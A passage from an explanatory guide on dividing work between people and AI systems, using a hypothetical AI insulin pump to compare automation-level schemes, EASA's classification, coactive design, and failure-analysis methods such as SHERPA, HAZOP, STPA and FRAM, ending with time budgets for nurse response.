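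The AI pump heavily automates all four stages. With today's smart pump, the nurse does most of the first three and the motor does the last. Many designs fall between these two, such as a pump that reads and forecasts but leaves the choice of dose to the nurse.

Designers can also vary how much say the nurse has over a dose. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of 1978 has ten levels of automation, four of which would give these pumps:

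- Level 4: the pump suggests a dose and the nurse programs it.
- Level 5: the pump gives the dose if the nurse approves.
- Level 6: the nurse has a limited time, say two minutes, to veto the dose.
- Level 7: the pump changes the dose and then informs the nurse.

At level 5, a nurse who is busy elsewhere delays insulin that the patient needs. At level 6, the pump delivers the insulin on time unless the nurse objects, but the nurse may never have seen the message. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring such trade-offs between options.

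Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a design procedure. The design team picks a task, identifies its stage, chooses a level of automation and assesses the effect on the operator's workload and situation awareness. It then considers reliability and cost, and redesigns if the result fails on any of these. SafeTeam objects that this assumes the team understands the task from the start, so problems may emerge only after it has spent money on the automation. Designers may also treat a level as a target to reach, and a single level for a whole system hides the differences between its tasks.

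Some experiments suggest that the degree of automation matters. SafeTeam cites work from the 1990s in which intermediate levels of automation reduced the problems caused by removing people from control, and a 2012 flight simulator study in which pilots felt less in control as autopilot assistance increased. Predictions for real workplaces are less certain. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where teamwork and trust also affect the outcome. An intensive care team can therefore use the stages and levels to generate designs, but would still have to test how nurses behave with each design.

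### Levels by the authority left to the user

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification of AI on the four stages. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The less authority the user keeps, the higher the level.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | User's authority |
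|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to acquire or analyse information | Predicts or reorganises incoming information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Lands the aircraft unless the pilot chooses to abort | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, shares an understanding of the situation and renegotiates tasks | Works as a virtual co-pilot | Partial |
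| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in after an alert | Flies a fleet of drones that one operator oversees | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None given | Not applicable |

EASA does not regulate hospital pumps, but classifying one shows where its scheme is hard to apply. The AI pump would be at 2A if the nurse could check every dose change and stop any of them. In the second task analysis, however, the nurse looks at the pump at intervals and otherwise responds to alarms, which is closer to 3A. A manufacturer could still claim 2A because the pump has a stop button. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. In a later paper, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises regulators to ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

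Applicants must also classify the system by the high-level tasks that the user and the AI carry out together. EASA warns against "slicing" the system into low-level functions, because the whole system takes the highest level that any of its functions reaches. Suppose the pump's engineers list a function that decides many times a second how far to turn the motor. No nurse is supposed to supervise that function, so on its own it would look like 3B, and the whole pump would then be classified as 3B. The engineers can avoid this by classifying the task of keeping the patient's blood sugar in range, because the nurse has a part in that task.

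The level helps determine how much evidence an applicant has to produce, so setting it too high creates unnecessary work. A system keeps the same level even if it does less in some phases of flight. EASA based the three broad levels on industry's forecasts of what it would build, and describes the classification as merely a consistent reference for all parts of aviation. EASA gives no accident or performance data to show that one level is safer than another.

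The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2 and covered only models that do not change after approval, which would probably exclude a pump that keeps learning from its patient. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending the guidance to Level 3 while also working on formal rules. The agency's current scheme also has a Level 0, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into decisions.

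### Interdependence analysis

Under EASA's guidance, a task belongs to either the user or the AI at a given moment, not both. In its example of a descent, the AI manages the speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. But lowering the nose makes an aircraft speed up, so each has to allow for what the other is doing. Designers can record such dependencies and design for them using interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed as part of a method called coactive design.

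SafeTeam explains that coactive design separates a machine's ability to do a task from its authority to do it. People tend to trust a pump too much if it has much authority but little ability, while an able pump that needs permission for everything is underused. But a system that is both capable and independent tends to become opaque to the people working with it. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask what the person and the machine need from each other.

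The analyst begins with an HTA and adds the knowledge and abilities that each task requires, often from a cognitive task analysis. For each task, the analyst lists who could do it and who could assist, including combinations that nobody has planned to use. The analyst then writes down what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. The designers choose a display, control or procedure to meet each need, and check whether it has created new needs elsewhere. These three rows for the pump are illustrative.

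| Task | Who can do it | Who can assist | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the dose | The pump, or the nurse by hand but with little recent practice | The nurse, who knows about planned scans and changes to feeding | Nurse: the blood sugar and current rate. Pump: whether the feed is running | Nurse: the next dose change. Pump: when the feed will stop | The nurse can freeze the dose or narrow its limits |
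| Find out why the blood sugar is not falling | The nurse, by inspecting the line and the patient | The pump, by showing when the patient stopped responding | Nurse: doses and readings on one timeline. Pump: what the nurse found | Nurse: whether the pump will raise the dose during the inspection | The pump can request an inspection, and the nurse can block further increases |
| Take back control | The nurse | The pump, by holding a rate until the nurse is ready | Nurse: who is in control. Pump: whether the nurse has accepted | Nurse: how soon the pump will reach its dose limit | The nurse can take control and later return it |

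Each entry in the last three columns becomes a requirement. The first row requires the pump to accept a signal from the feeding equipment or the nurse that the feed has stopped, and to show a dose change before making it. The second requires the pump not to raise the dose while it waits for the result of an inspection. The third requires a constant display of who controls the dose. The second row also reveals a weakness, since the pump relies on the nurse to inspect the line and the nurse may be busy. A sensor that detects a loose connection would reduce that dependence.

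Several experiments support the entries under "observe" and "predict". SafeTeam cites studies in which people performed better when an automated system revealed more of its intentions and reasoning, with workload unchanged or lower. In another study, from 2018, messages about what an automated system would do next made people feel more in control. These results are a reason to tell the nurse about the next dose change, but they do not show that analysts who fill in such a table will identify the right needs. Johnson and colleagues have reported empirical support for a related claim, that in complex problems the harm from a machine's opacity can outweigh the benefits of its autonomy if designers neglect interdependence.

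The method takes a lot of work because it needs a full task analysis first. SafeTeam also warns that people's work changes once they have new equipment, so a display that met their original needs may not meet their new ones. If the hospital gives each nurse another patient because of the pump, the nurse will have less time for the inspections in the second row.

### Operations sequence diagrams

An operations sequence diagram shows when each step happens, which an interdependence table does not. This matters because a handover can fail when two correct steps happen in the wrong order. Each person and machine has its own column, with time running down the page. Symbols mark actions, decisions and waits, and lines between the columns show where information passes.

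The diagram below is written in words. At the start, the insulin line has worked loose without anyone noticing. The times are invented.

| Minute | Pump | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads a third high blood sugar, raises the rate and displays the uncertainty marker | Is with another patient and cannot see the screen |
| 10 | Reaches its highest permitted rate and sounds the alarm | Hears the alarm while changing a dressing |
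| 12 | Continues at the highest rate and repeats the alarm | Finishes the dressing and walks over |
| 13 | Displays its doses and readings on one timeline | Sees that the patient stopped responding an hour ago |
| 14 | Continues at the highest rate | Inspects the line and finds the loose connection |
| 15 | Stops, and confirms that the nurse has control | Takes control and pauses the infusion |
| 16 | Remains paused | Reconnects the line and takes a blood sample |
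| 18 | Runs at the nurse's rate | Works out a new rate and enters it |

The uncertainty marker appeared ten minutes before the alarm, but the nurse could not see it. Between minutes 10 and 15, neither the pump nor the nurse was adjusting the dose. The most dangerous point was minute 15. The pump had raised its rate while little or no insulin was reaching the patient, so a nurse who reconnected the line before pausing the infusion would deliver that full rate. The HTA included steps for finding the cause and then choosing a rate, but no step for pausing the infusion.

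The designers could make the pump drop to a lower rate whenever it sounds this alarm. That would protect a patient with a loose line but undertreat one who has become resistant to insulin, and the pump cannot distinguish between the two cases. Clinicians still have to make this choice, which the diagram only identifies.

A diagram covers only one course of events, so the team would need others, such as one where the nurse is on a break or one where two pumps sound at once. The times in this diagram are invented, which also limits what the team can conclude from it. Five minutes without adjustment might be typical or far too optimistic. The team can film nurses in a simulated ward and replace the guesses with measured times.

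### A three-phase procedure for non-specialists

SafeTeam's procedure combines HTA with the four stages and coactive design. In the first phase, the team models the current work as an HTA. It gives each person or machine a colour, notes the equipment each task uses, and labels each task at the bottom of the hierarchy with one of the four stages. A task that needs two labels may need to be split.

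In the second phase, the team copies the diagram and edits it to show the proposed system, changing the colour of the card for each task that a digital assistant takes over. The team then discusses the consequences, using prompts about workload, job satisfaction and the tasks that follow. For example, one prompt concerns a person who used to analyse information before making a decision. If a machine now does the analysis, the team has to work out what will support the decision instead. Finally, the team moves the bottom-level tasks into a table and marks those that are new, reassigned or dependent on a reassigned task.

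In the third phase, the team adds columns for risks and for design ideas that would reduce them. The procedure includes questions for each stage, such as what would happen if data arrived late or a person disagreed with the machine's recommendation. When no design idea deals with a risk, the team returns to the second phase and divides the work differently.

SafeTeam's worked example is an assistant that predicts when an aircraft's approach to landing will become unstable. The table lists two risks from wrong predictions. A false one could make the pilots abort a landing unnecessarily, which carries its own risk, and a missed one could leave them believing an unstable approach is safe. The design column beside these risks contains only "To be decided". For the pilot who monitors the aircraft's speed, the table lists complacency and nuisance alerts, and includes recurring training and suitable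 alert limits as proposed measures. The procedure helped the team identify how the assistant might affect a task the pilot still performed, but it did not produce a way to deal with the assistant's own errors.

There is little evidence yet that the procedure improves designs, and the project's 2023 report described the final version as "still untested". The aim of getting 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort comes from a general rule of thumb, and nobody measured either figure. SafeTeam intended the procedure mainly for changes to existing systems, so a hospital might have to adapt it for the nurse's new supervisory work.

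### Dividing the AI into parts that people can direct

All these methods can still leave the nurse approving doses without being able to follow the AI's reasoning. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) doubt that explanations alone will solve this, because a person who receives an explanation still only accepts or rejects the result. They propose replacing one large AI with many "primitives", small autonomous components whose purpose and workings people can easily understand. The person would set the goals and priorities and decide which primitives to use.

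The method finds these components in an HTA. The analyst rates each task at the bottom of the hierarchy as low, medium or high on three criteria:

- Clarity of purpose: a person can see at once what the component is for.
- Process transparency: a person can follow how it reaches a result, without knowing the AI's internal workings.
- Granularity: it does a complete and manageable piece of work that combines well with others.

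If a task does not score high on all three, the analyst moves up a level and rates the larger task above it. In the example from Dettling and colleagues, a railway controller deals with a disrupted line. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. Finding the trains that will cross the affected section during a given period is a better candidate because the controller can name the inputs and understand the rule.

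For the insulin pump, "keep the blood sugar in range" would fail for the same reason as the rerouting strategy. A component that forecasts the next hour's blood sugar at a given insulin rate might pass. A nurse could run the forecast with the feed on and again with it off, then choose the rate. The nurse would keep practising the judgement that the fully automatic pump takes over, and would have grounds for questioning a strange forecast.

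The criteria may also exclude the work for which AI is most useful. An ordinary database search can find the trains that cross a section of track, but the person still has the harder task of choosing between rerouting strategies. A learned model might forecast blood sugar accurately but score poorly on process transparency because no nurse could follow its steps. Directing several components for each patient also takes time and leaves a nurse with less attention for other patients.

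Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested any primitives, but they plan to evaluate them for system performance and human acceptance. For the pump, a useful trial would compare nurses who direct such components with nurses who supervise the fully automatic version, and include cases where the forecast is wrong.

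## Predicting how people and AI will fail together

Once designers have divided the work between the nurse and the pump, they need to find out how that division could fail. Several methods can do this, each starting from a different idea of what a failure is. This section compares them on task 5 of the second task analysis, in which the nurse takes back control. As in the operations sequence diagram, the pump has reached its highest permitted rate and sounded its alarm, and the nurse doesn't yet know whether the line is loose or the patient has stopped responding to insulin. The pump entries below are illustrative.

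### SHERPA: errors from a fixed list

David Embrey published the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) in 1986 for the nuclear industry. The analyst starts from a finished HTA and sorts each step at the bottom of the hierarchy into one of five types. Each type has its own list of possible errors. The version in Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, has 24 errors in all:

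- **Action:** too long or too short, mistimed, in the wrong direction, too little or too much, too fast or too slow, misaligned, right action on the wrong object, wrong action on the right object, omitted.
- **Checking:** omitted, incomplete, right check on the wrong object, wrong check on the right object, too early or too late.
- **Information retrieval:** not obtained, wrong, incomplete, misinterpreted.
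- **Communication:** not given, wrong, incomplete, unclear.
- **Selection:** omitted, wrong.

The analyst goes through the list with people who do the job and keeps only the errors they find credible for that step. For each one, the analyst records the consequence, any later chance to recover, and a remedy. Many analysts also note what makes the error more likely, such as a heavy workload, and some estimate its probability. In British industrial practice, the analyst looks first for remedies that reduce reliance on people, then for ones that make the task easier.

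| Step | Credible error | Consequence | Recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Find out why the pump raised the alarm | Check incomplete: the nurse reads the screen but does not inspect the line | The nurse concludes that the patient is resistant and raises the rate, while the insulin leaks into the bed | The next blood sample shows no response | A sensor that detects a loose connection |
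| 5.2 Review the dose history and forecast, and choose a rate | Information misinterpreted: the nurse takes a forecast for a measured value | The nurse chooses a rate for a blood sugar the patient does not have | The blood sample in 5.3 | Show forecasts on a separate part of the screen |
| 5.4 Decide whether to return control to the pump | Action mistimed: the nurse returns control before the blood sugar has settled | The pump adjusts the dose while the earlier insulin is still taking effect | None until the blood sugar falls | The pump refuses control until several readings are steady |

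The table gives designers specific changes to make, each clearly linked to an error. However, all three errors are the nurse's. The pump's behaviour appears only as background, because the analyst drew the errors from a list written for people.

### HAZOP: departures from the intended step

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses more general prompts. Chemical engineers developed it for process plants, where a team asked what would happen in each part of the design if there were, say, more flow than intended, or none. For each step, the team states what should happen, applies a guide word such as "more" or "no", and decides whether the deviation makes sense. It then records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. For the step "the pump hands control to the nurse", seven guide words give these deviations.

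| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | The pump reaches its limit but no alarm sounds | Nobody takes over |
| Part of | Control passes to the nurse, but the dose history does not appear | The nurse chooses a rate without knowing how much insulin the pump has given |
| Reverse | Control returns to the pump while the nurse is inspecting the line | The rate rises just as the nurse reconnects it |
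| In addition | A second patient's pump hands over at the same moment | One patient waits |
| Other than | The alert goes to the nurse from the previous shift | A delay that nobody notices |
| Early | The pump hands over after every brief rise in blood sugar | Nurses stop hurrying to the alarm |
| Late | The pump hands over when the blood sugar is already dangerous | The nurse has little time to find the cause |

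SHERPA's list has no obvious place for the second pump or for control that returns by itself. HAZOP is broader but takes time. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven guide words. Applying these to the 13 lowest entries in the pump's second task analysis would produce 143 combinations.

Hamrikova and colleagues use HTA to shorten this work by reserving detailed HAZOP for critical steps. These include steps where a person and a robot share a space, where something could crush a hand, or where the person or robot has to wait for the other's signal, as well as non-routine work such as maintenance. The crushing criterion doesn't apply to an infusion pump, but the criteria for signals and non-routine work do, and both would select task 5.

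Their example is a workstation where a robot presses bearings into skateboard wheels and a person fits the wheels to the board. For the step of collecting a wheel, the guide word "before" suggests a scenario in which the person reaches in before the robot has stopped. The team then scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for severity and for likelihood, and multiplies the two scores. A puncture wound to the hand scored 7 × 9 = 63. With cameras to detect hands and limits on the robot's force, the score fell to 3 × 2 = 6. The six authors agreed on both sets of scores among themselves. The workstation exists only in simulation and nobody has built the safeguards, so the lower score is a forecast.

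One of their rules requires additional safety measures for any scenario with a severity of 7 or more, however unlikely the team thinks it is. This rule would be useful elsewhere. Annett and Duncan's p × c rule, for example, has no such protection against underestimating the probability.

### STPA: unsafe control

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. The team first names the losses and hazards it wants to prevent, such as dangerously low blood sugar. It then draws the control loops. In the inner loop, the pump changes the insulin rate, the patient's blood sugar responds, and a sensor sends back a reading. In the outer loop, the nurse sets limits, pauses the infusion or takes over, and gets information from the display and the alarm. Both controllers,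 the nurse and the pump, rely on a model of the patient. The nurse's model is a mental picture, and the pump's is a calculated estimate of how the patient responds to insulin.

Next, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. This table shows them for "the pump raises the insulin rate".

| Kind of unsafe control action | On the pump |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pump holds the rate while the blood sugar of a patient with sepsis climbs |
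| Given when it causes a hazard | The pump raises the rate while the line is loose |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pump raises the rate just after a nurse has stopped the feed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pump holds its highest rate after the blood sugar has started to fall |

Finally, the team works out why a controller might act in each of these ways, and writes requirements to prevent it. The second row leads to a hazard that the other methods missed. While the line is loose, the pump records doses that have no visible effect, and its software wrongly learns that this patient needs more insulin. The nurse finds the leak, reconnects the line and waits for steady readings before returning control. The pump then overdoses the patient because of what it learned during the leak. The nurse made no mistake in task 5, and no part of the pump broke.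 The designers need to give the nurse a way to mark the period of the leak, and make the software discard what it learned then.

Analysts have applied STPA to computer-aided diagnosis as well as to robots, but it takes considerable time and data. Hamrikova and colleagues describe a study of a collaborative robot in which the analysts could cover only part of the system because the whole was too complex. Results also depend on the analysts' experience, and STPA gives no probabilities. Hamrikova and colleagues consider STPA a strong method but chose HTA and HAZOP instead, largely because STPA requires so much modelling.

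### FRAM: ordinary variation that combines

Furniss and colleagues studied infusions with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed. The analyst describes a system as a set of functions, meaning activities that people, machines or organisations carry out. Each function has six aspects, shown here for "take back control":

- **Input**, which starts it: the pump's alarm.
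- **Output**, which it produces: an insulin rate chosen by the nurse.
- **Precondition**, which has to be true first: the infusion is on hold.
- **Resource**, which it needs or uses up: a free nurse and a blood glucose meter.
- **Control**, which guides it: the insulin protocol and the prescribed range.
- **Time**, which limits it: the minutes before the blood sugar becomes dangerous.

The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another function, and these links are called couplings. After identifying the functions, the analyst asks staff how each one varies in practice and why, traces the effects through the couplings, and looks for ways to monitor or manage the variation.

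Suppose a nurse stops a patient's feed before a scan and, because the porters are waiting, plans to enter the change on the pump later. The shift then ends, and the handover is short because a new patient is arriving. When the alarm sounds, the next nurse finds the loose line, pauses the infusion, reconnects the line and sets the usual rate for a high reading. That rate is meant for a patient who is being fed, so the blood sugar drops sharply. FRAM shows how the late entry and the short handover, both common shortcuts, can become dangerous together. SHERPA could have listed both, but in separate rows with separate remedies.

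Such shortcuts are easy to find in hospitals. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of drug infusions in a veterinary hospital, describes earlier FRAM research on medication for human patients. In that research, time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources contributed to staff skipping double-checks or doing them superficially.

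SHELL is a simpler checklist for the same broad concern. The letters stand for software (procedures and rules), hardware, environment, liveware (a person) and a second liveware (the other people involved). The analyst puts one person at the centre and looks for a poor fit between that person and each of the other elements, such as a nurse who can't hear the pump's alarm over a ventilator. Analysts have used it in air traffic control.

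### SHERPA and FRAM on the same hospital ward

Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues used both SHERPA and FRAM to analyse how staff in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in England notice and respond to a patient getting worse after an operation, and compared the two methods. One researcher with experience of both methods did both analyses. The SHERPA analysis drew on conversations with four clinicians, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and 14 workshops with staff including porters, managers and anaesthetists.

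The researcher used SHERPA and found at least one credible failure in every task. For example, a nurse might check a patient too late, or a junior doctor might miss internal bleeding in someone who looked young and healthy. Heavy workload, short staffing and inexperience came up repeatedly, and most of the remedies concerned staffing, training and procedures. The researcher sometimes recorded a shortage as a person's error. One entry was a failure to request a transfer to intensive care, but the contributing factor listed was that intensive care had no free bed.

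The FRAM analysis revealed reasons for behaviour that SHERPA had classed as failure. Nurses sometimes delayed measuring a patient's vital signs so that the patient could sleep, or because another patient seemed sicker. Doctors who were worried about a patient asked for more frequent checks before the official warning score required them. Sujan and colleagues add that including such decisions in an HTA would make its plans very complicated.

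FRAM had weaknesses too. It gave less detail about individual steps, such as how someone uses a device's screen. Some of its recommendations, such as shared workspaces and treatment plans that anticipate complications, were harder to connect to a particular risk and could exceed a project team's authority. Another recommendation, a machine-learning tool to predict which patients will get worse, would need its own safety analysis.

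The comparison cannot establish which method is better, and Sujan and colleagues do not claim that it does. The FRAM analysis involved many more staff, which could partly explain why its account was richer. The same researcher did both analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the other. The study also did not measure whether either set of recommendations made patients safer. It does support using the methods for different purposes. A team working on a pump could use SHERPA to analyse the screens and controls, and FRAM to analyse the feeding, scans and handovers that surround the pump's use.

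### Do SHERPA's predictions come true?

A method can produce a long list of plausible errors without showing that people will make them. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber argue that researchers should judge error-prediction methods by measuring their predictions, rather than by their popularity or whether users like them. They compared three groups of people who predicted the errors that users would make with a vending machine. One group used SHERPA, another used a method called task analysis for error identification, and the third relied on their own judgement.

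Stanton and Baber recommend a measure from signal detection theory that counts both hits and false alarms. Suppose SHERPA's list allows 100 combinations of step and error for a pump, and nurses in a trial make 10 of them. An analyst predicted 20 errors, including 8 of those 10. The hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 12 out of the 90 errors that did not happen, or 13%. More than half of the analyst's predictions were wrong, even though both rates look good. The rates also depend on the size of the trial. If a lethal slip happens once in 1,000 infusions, a trial of 50 infusions will probably count a correct prediction of it as a false alarm.

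Sujan and colleagues cite research that found SHERPA had good reliability and validity across several studies. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Young and colleagues call the validation results encouraging and rank SHERPA among the best methods available, but they found little published research on cockpit tasks and set out to test it there. Neville Stanton co-wrote all three validation studies described here, so replications by other groups would strengthen the case for SHERPA.

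*Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) compared a newer method, the Human Error Template, with three existing ones on an approach and landing. It also tested whether combining several analysts' predictions would catch more errors. If a team keeps every error that anyone predicts, adding an analyst can raise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but can't lower either. In the pump example, a second analyst might find a ninth real error and add six false ones, bringing the hit rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. That may be worthwhile when a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm takes ten minutes to discuss.

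A vending machine also behaves in much the same way every day, so success at predicting how people use one is weaker evidence that predictions will be accurate for a pump that adjusts to each patient.

### Failures that older error lists lack

AI can produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one. In another part of their 2020 pump scenario, Sujan and colleagues imagine a patient whose sepsis requires tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed such patients before, but this time it does not detect the need. The display shows a steady trend and a reasonable dose. SHERPA has an entry for obtaining wrong information, but the usual remedy is for someone to check it, and here nothing on the screen would prompt a check. Sujan and colleagues cite mammography research in which wrong computer classifications made radiologists perform worse on certain difficult cases.

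AI can also lose accuracy without giving any sign of it. Preston and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which an AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but its accuracy fell significantly when they did not. A broken sensor often produces an error message or an absurd reading, but a model's answer for a patient unlike those in its training data may look the same as its other answers.

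A third problem occurs when the person and the AI act on conflicting information about the situation. Suppose the nurse presses a button to silence the alarm, but the pump's software registers the press as acceptance of control. The nurse goes to fetch a new line, assuming that the pump is still controlling the dose, and for several minutes neither is controlling it. Even a person who knows about a handover needs time to catch up. Sujan and colleagues cite driving research in which people took up to eight seconds to regain full control of an automated car, which could travel more than 200 metres in that time at motorway speed.

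*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to search early in design for ways people and AI could fail together. The analyst draws two decision loops side by side, one for the person and one for the machine, each with the stages observe, orient, decide and act. Wherever information crosses between the loops, the analyst considers six aspects of the machine's behaviour.

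| Category | Question for the analyst | Example on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | Doses suit most patients, but fewer of those with sepsis |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | The pump consistently gives too little to heavier patients |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two identical sets of readings lead to different doses |
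| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A tiny rise in blood sugar makes the pump switch dosing scales, and a tiny fall makes it switch back |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | The pump gives a doubtful reading the same weight as a reliable one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the intended use? | Doses become erratic in a patient on an unusually large amount of steroids |

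The analyst also considers whether the person will use the output as the designers intended. Larwood and colleagues sort the possibilities into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure.

One example is a hypothetical AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It is based on a real incident in 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. Possible causes include unusual data (a robustness problem) and a recommended order that keeps changing (a stability problem). Afterwards the controller may ignore the AI even when it is right (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse).

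Tracing a failure this way shows where to interrupt it. The pump's designers could stop it switching back and forth between scales by requiring a clear rise in blood sugar before it changes and a clear fall before it changes back. Robustness is harder to deal with. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the user when conditions approach the system's limits, but accept that those limits may be difficult to detect.

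The categories are a useful addition to HAZOP's guide words, since a team could apply both at the same step. Larwood and colleagues present them as a starting point to extend and adapt. They have demonstrated the procedure only on their invented example, so nobody yet knows whether an experienced team would find more real failures with it than without it.

### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Safety teams have begun to use language models to write these analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests of the models' output. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards. Qi and colleagues had four models carry out a HAZOP, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues reported that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 wrote for an STPA. These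 studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date.

Siddique's main concern is that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft may look for fewer hazards beyond it, even if every line of the draft is correct. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow. Suppose the draft arranges the pump's hazards by component (battery, motor, sensor, software). An engineer can easily think of another component, but is less likely to think of the nurse's break.

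Siddique describes four causes. The AI's draft shapes what engineers consider a hazard. Engineers spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for missing ones. They doubt hazards they find themselves if the AI did not list them. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

The paper turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that an engineer would find alone, and *s* the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after reading the draft. With one reviewer, the expected share found is:

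*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

Siddique sets *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85. The four causes reduce the engineer's ability to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10, of its normal level. Together, the engineer and the AI then find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, of the hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. Siddique calculates 90% if the engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, and 88% if three engineers and the AI work separately and combine their results. If the AI only handles formatting and cross-references, the figure is 84%.

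Siddique describes the inputs behind these percentages as illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The biggest loss comes from the assumption that reviewers spend only 30% of their effort looking for what the draft missed.

The comparison between the arrangements is also less clear than it looks:

- In the version with three engineers, removing the AI from the formula lowers the result by only about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the extra people.
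- Siddique says that time pressure also affects an engineer who works first, but leaves it out of that formula. A 15% loss of ability, the figure Siddique suggests for engineers who work separately from the AI, would reduce the 90% to about 81%, below the engineer alone.
- Siddique states that starting from a draft does no harm once the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. The paper's own formula gives about 84%.

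The model also counts every hazard equally, so a missed overdose matters no more than a missed scratch on the casing.

Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants that offers some evidence for the general concern. Those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on work that was beyond the AI's abilities. But consulting differs from hazard analysis, and today's models can do more of the work. To test the concern directly, researchers could ask engineers to identify the hazards of a pump whose accident history the researchers know. Half would start from an AI draft and half from a blank page, with the same amount of time, and the researchers would count how many of the known hazards each group found.

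Until someone runs such a test, a team can take a low-effort precaution by completing its own analysis of the most dangerous tasks before opening the AI's version. It can also record whether a person or the AI first proposed each hazard. Siddique points out that a carefully reasoned table and a hastily approved draft can look identical, so an assessor who sees only the finished analysis cannot tell them apart.

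## Turning task analysis into performance requirements

A failure analysis of the insulin pump might show that the nurse could reach the patient too late. To test a design for this failure, the team must first set a maximum response time and decide how often it will accept a slower response. It needs such limits for the nurse, the pump and the joint system, because even a fast nurse cannot prevent harm that occurs before the alarm sounds. The pump's numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

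### Time budgets

In task 5 of the second task analysis, the nurse takes back control. Suppose a patient's liquid feed has stopped. The pump has cut the insulin to its lowest permitted rate, but the blood sugar keeps falling by 0.05 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) every minute. The alarm sounds at 5.5 mmol/L, 30 minutes before the blood sugar would fall to 4.0, which the team has chosen as the level that no patient should reach.

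The nurse needs time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the treatment then needs time to work. The time available has to exceed this total by some margin.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The nurse hears the alarm, leaves another patient and reaches the bed | 5 |
| Understand | The nurse reads the trend and finds that the feed is off | 4 |
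| Decide | The nurse chooses to stop the insulin and give glucose | 2 |
| Act | The nurse stops the pump, fetches the glucose and gives it | 4 |
| Take effect | The glucose halts the fall | 8 |
| Margin | | 7 |
| Time available | | 30 |

Each of the nurse's times is long enough to cover 95% of responses. If the team used averages, roughly half the responses would take longer than planned. Adding four slow times overestimates the total on an ordinary day, because few nurses are slow at every stage. On an understaffed night the total may be about right, since the same shortage slows every stage.

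The budget leads to three requirements:

- In 95% of falls, the pump sounds its alarm at least 30 minutes before the blood sugar would reach 4.0.
- In 95% of alarms, a nurse reaches the bed within 5 minutes, and in 95% of cases the nurse gives the glucose within 10 minutes of arriving.
- In 95% of falls, the blood sugar never reaches 4.0.

Meeting the first two requirements does not guarantee the third, because together they leave three ways to fail. If those failures are independent and any one of them leads to harm, the joint system succeeds in only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, of falls. The margin will prevent harm in some of the rest. A team that wants 95% overall should set that figure first and work backwards, which means about 98% for each of the three. One of the three is really a requirement on the hospital, because how soon a nurse reaches the bed depends on how many patients each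 nurse has.

If the blood sugar falls twice as fast, an alarm at 5.5 leaves only 15 minutes for a response that takes 23. To restore the 30 minutes, the pump would have to sound the alarm at 7.0, when the reading still looks normal. The alarm therefore has to depend on a forecast, which will sometimes be wrong.

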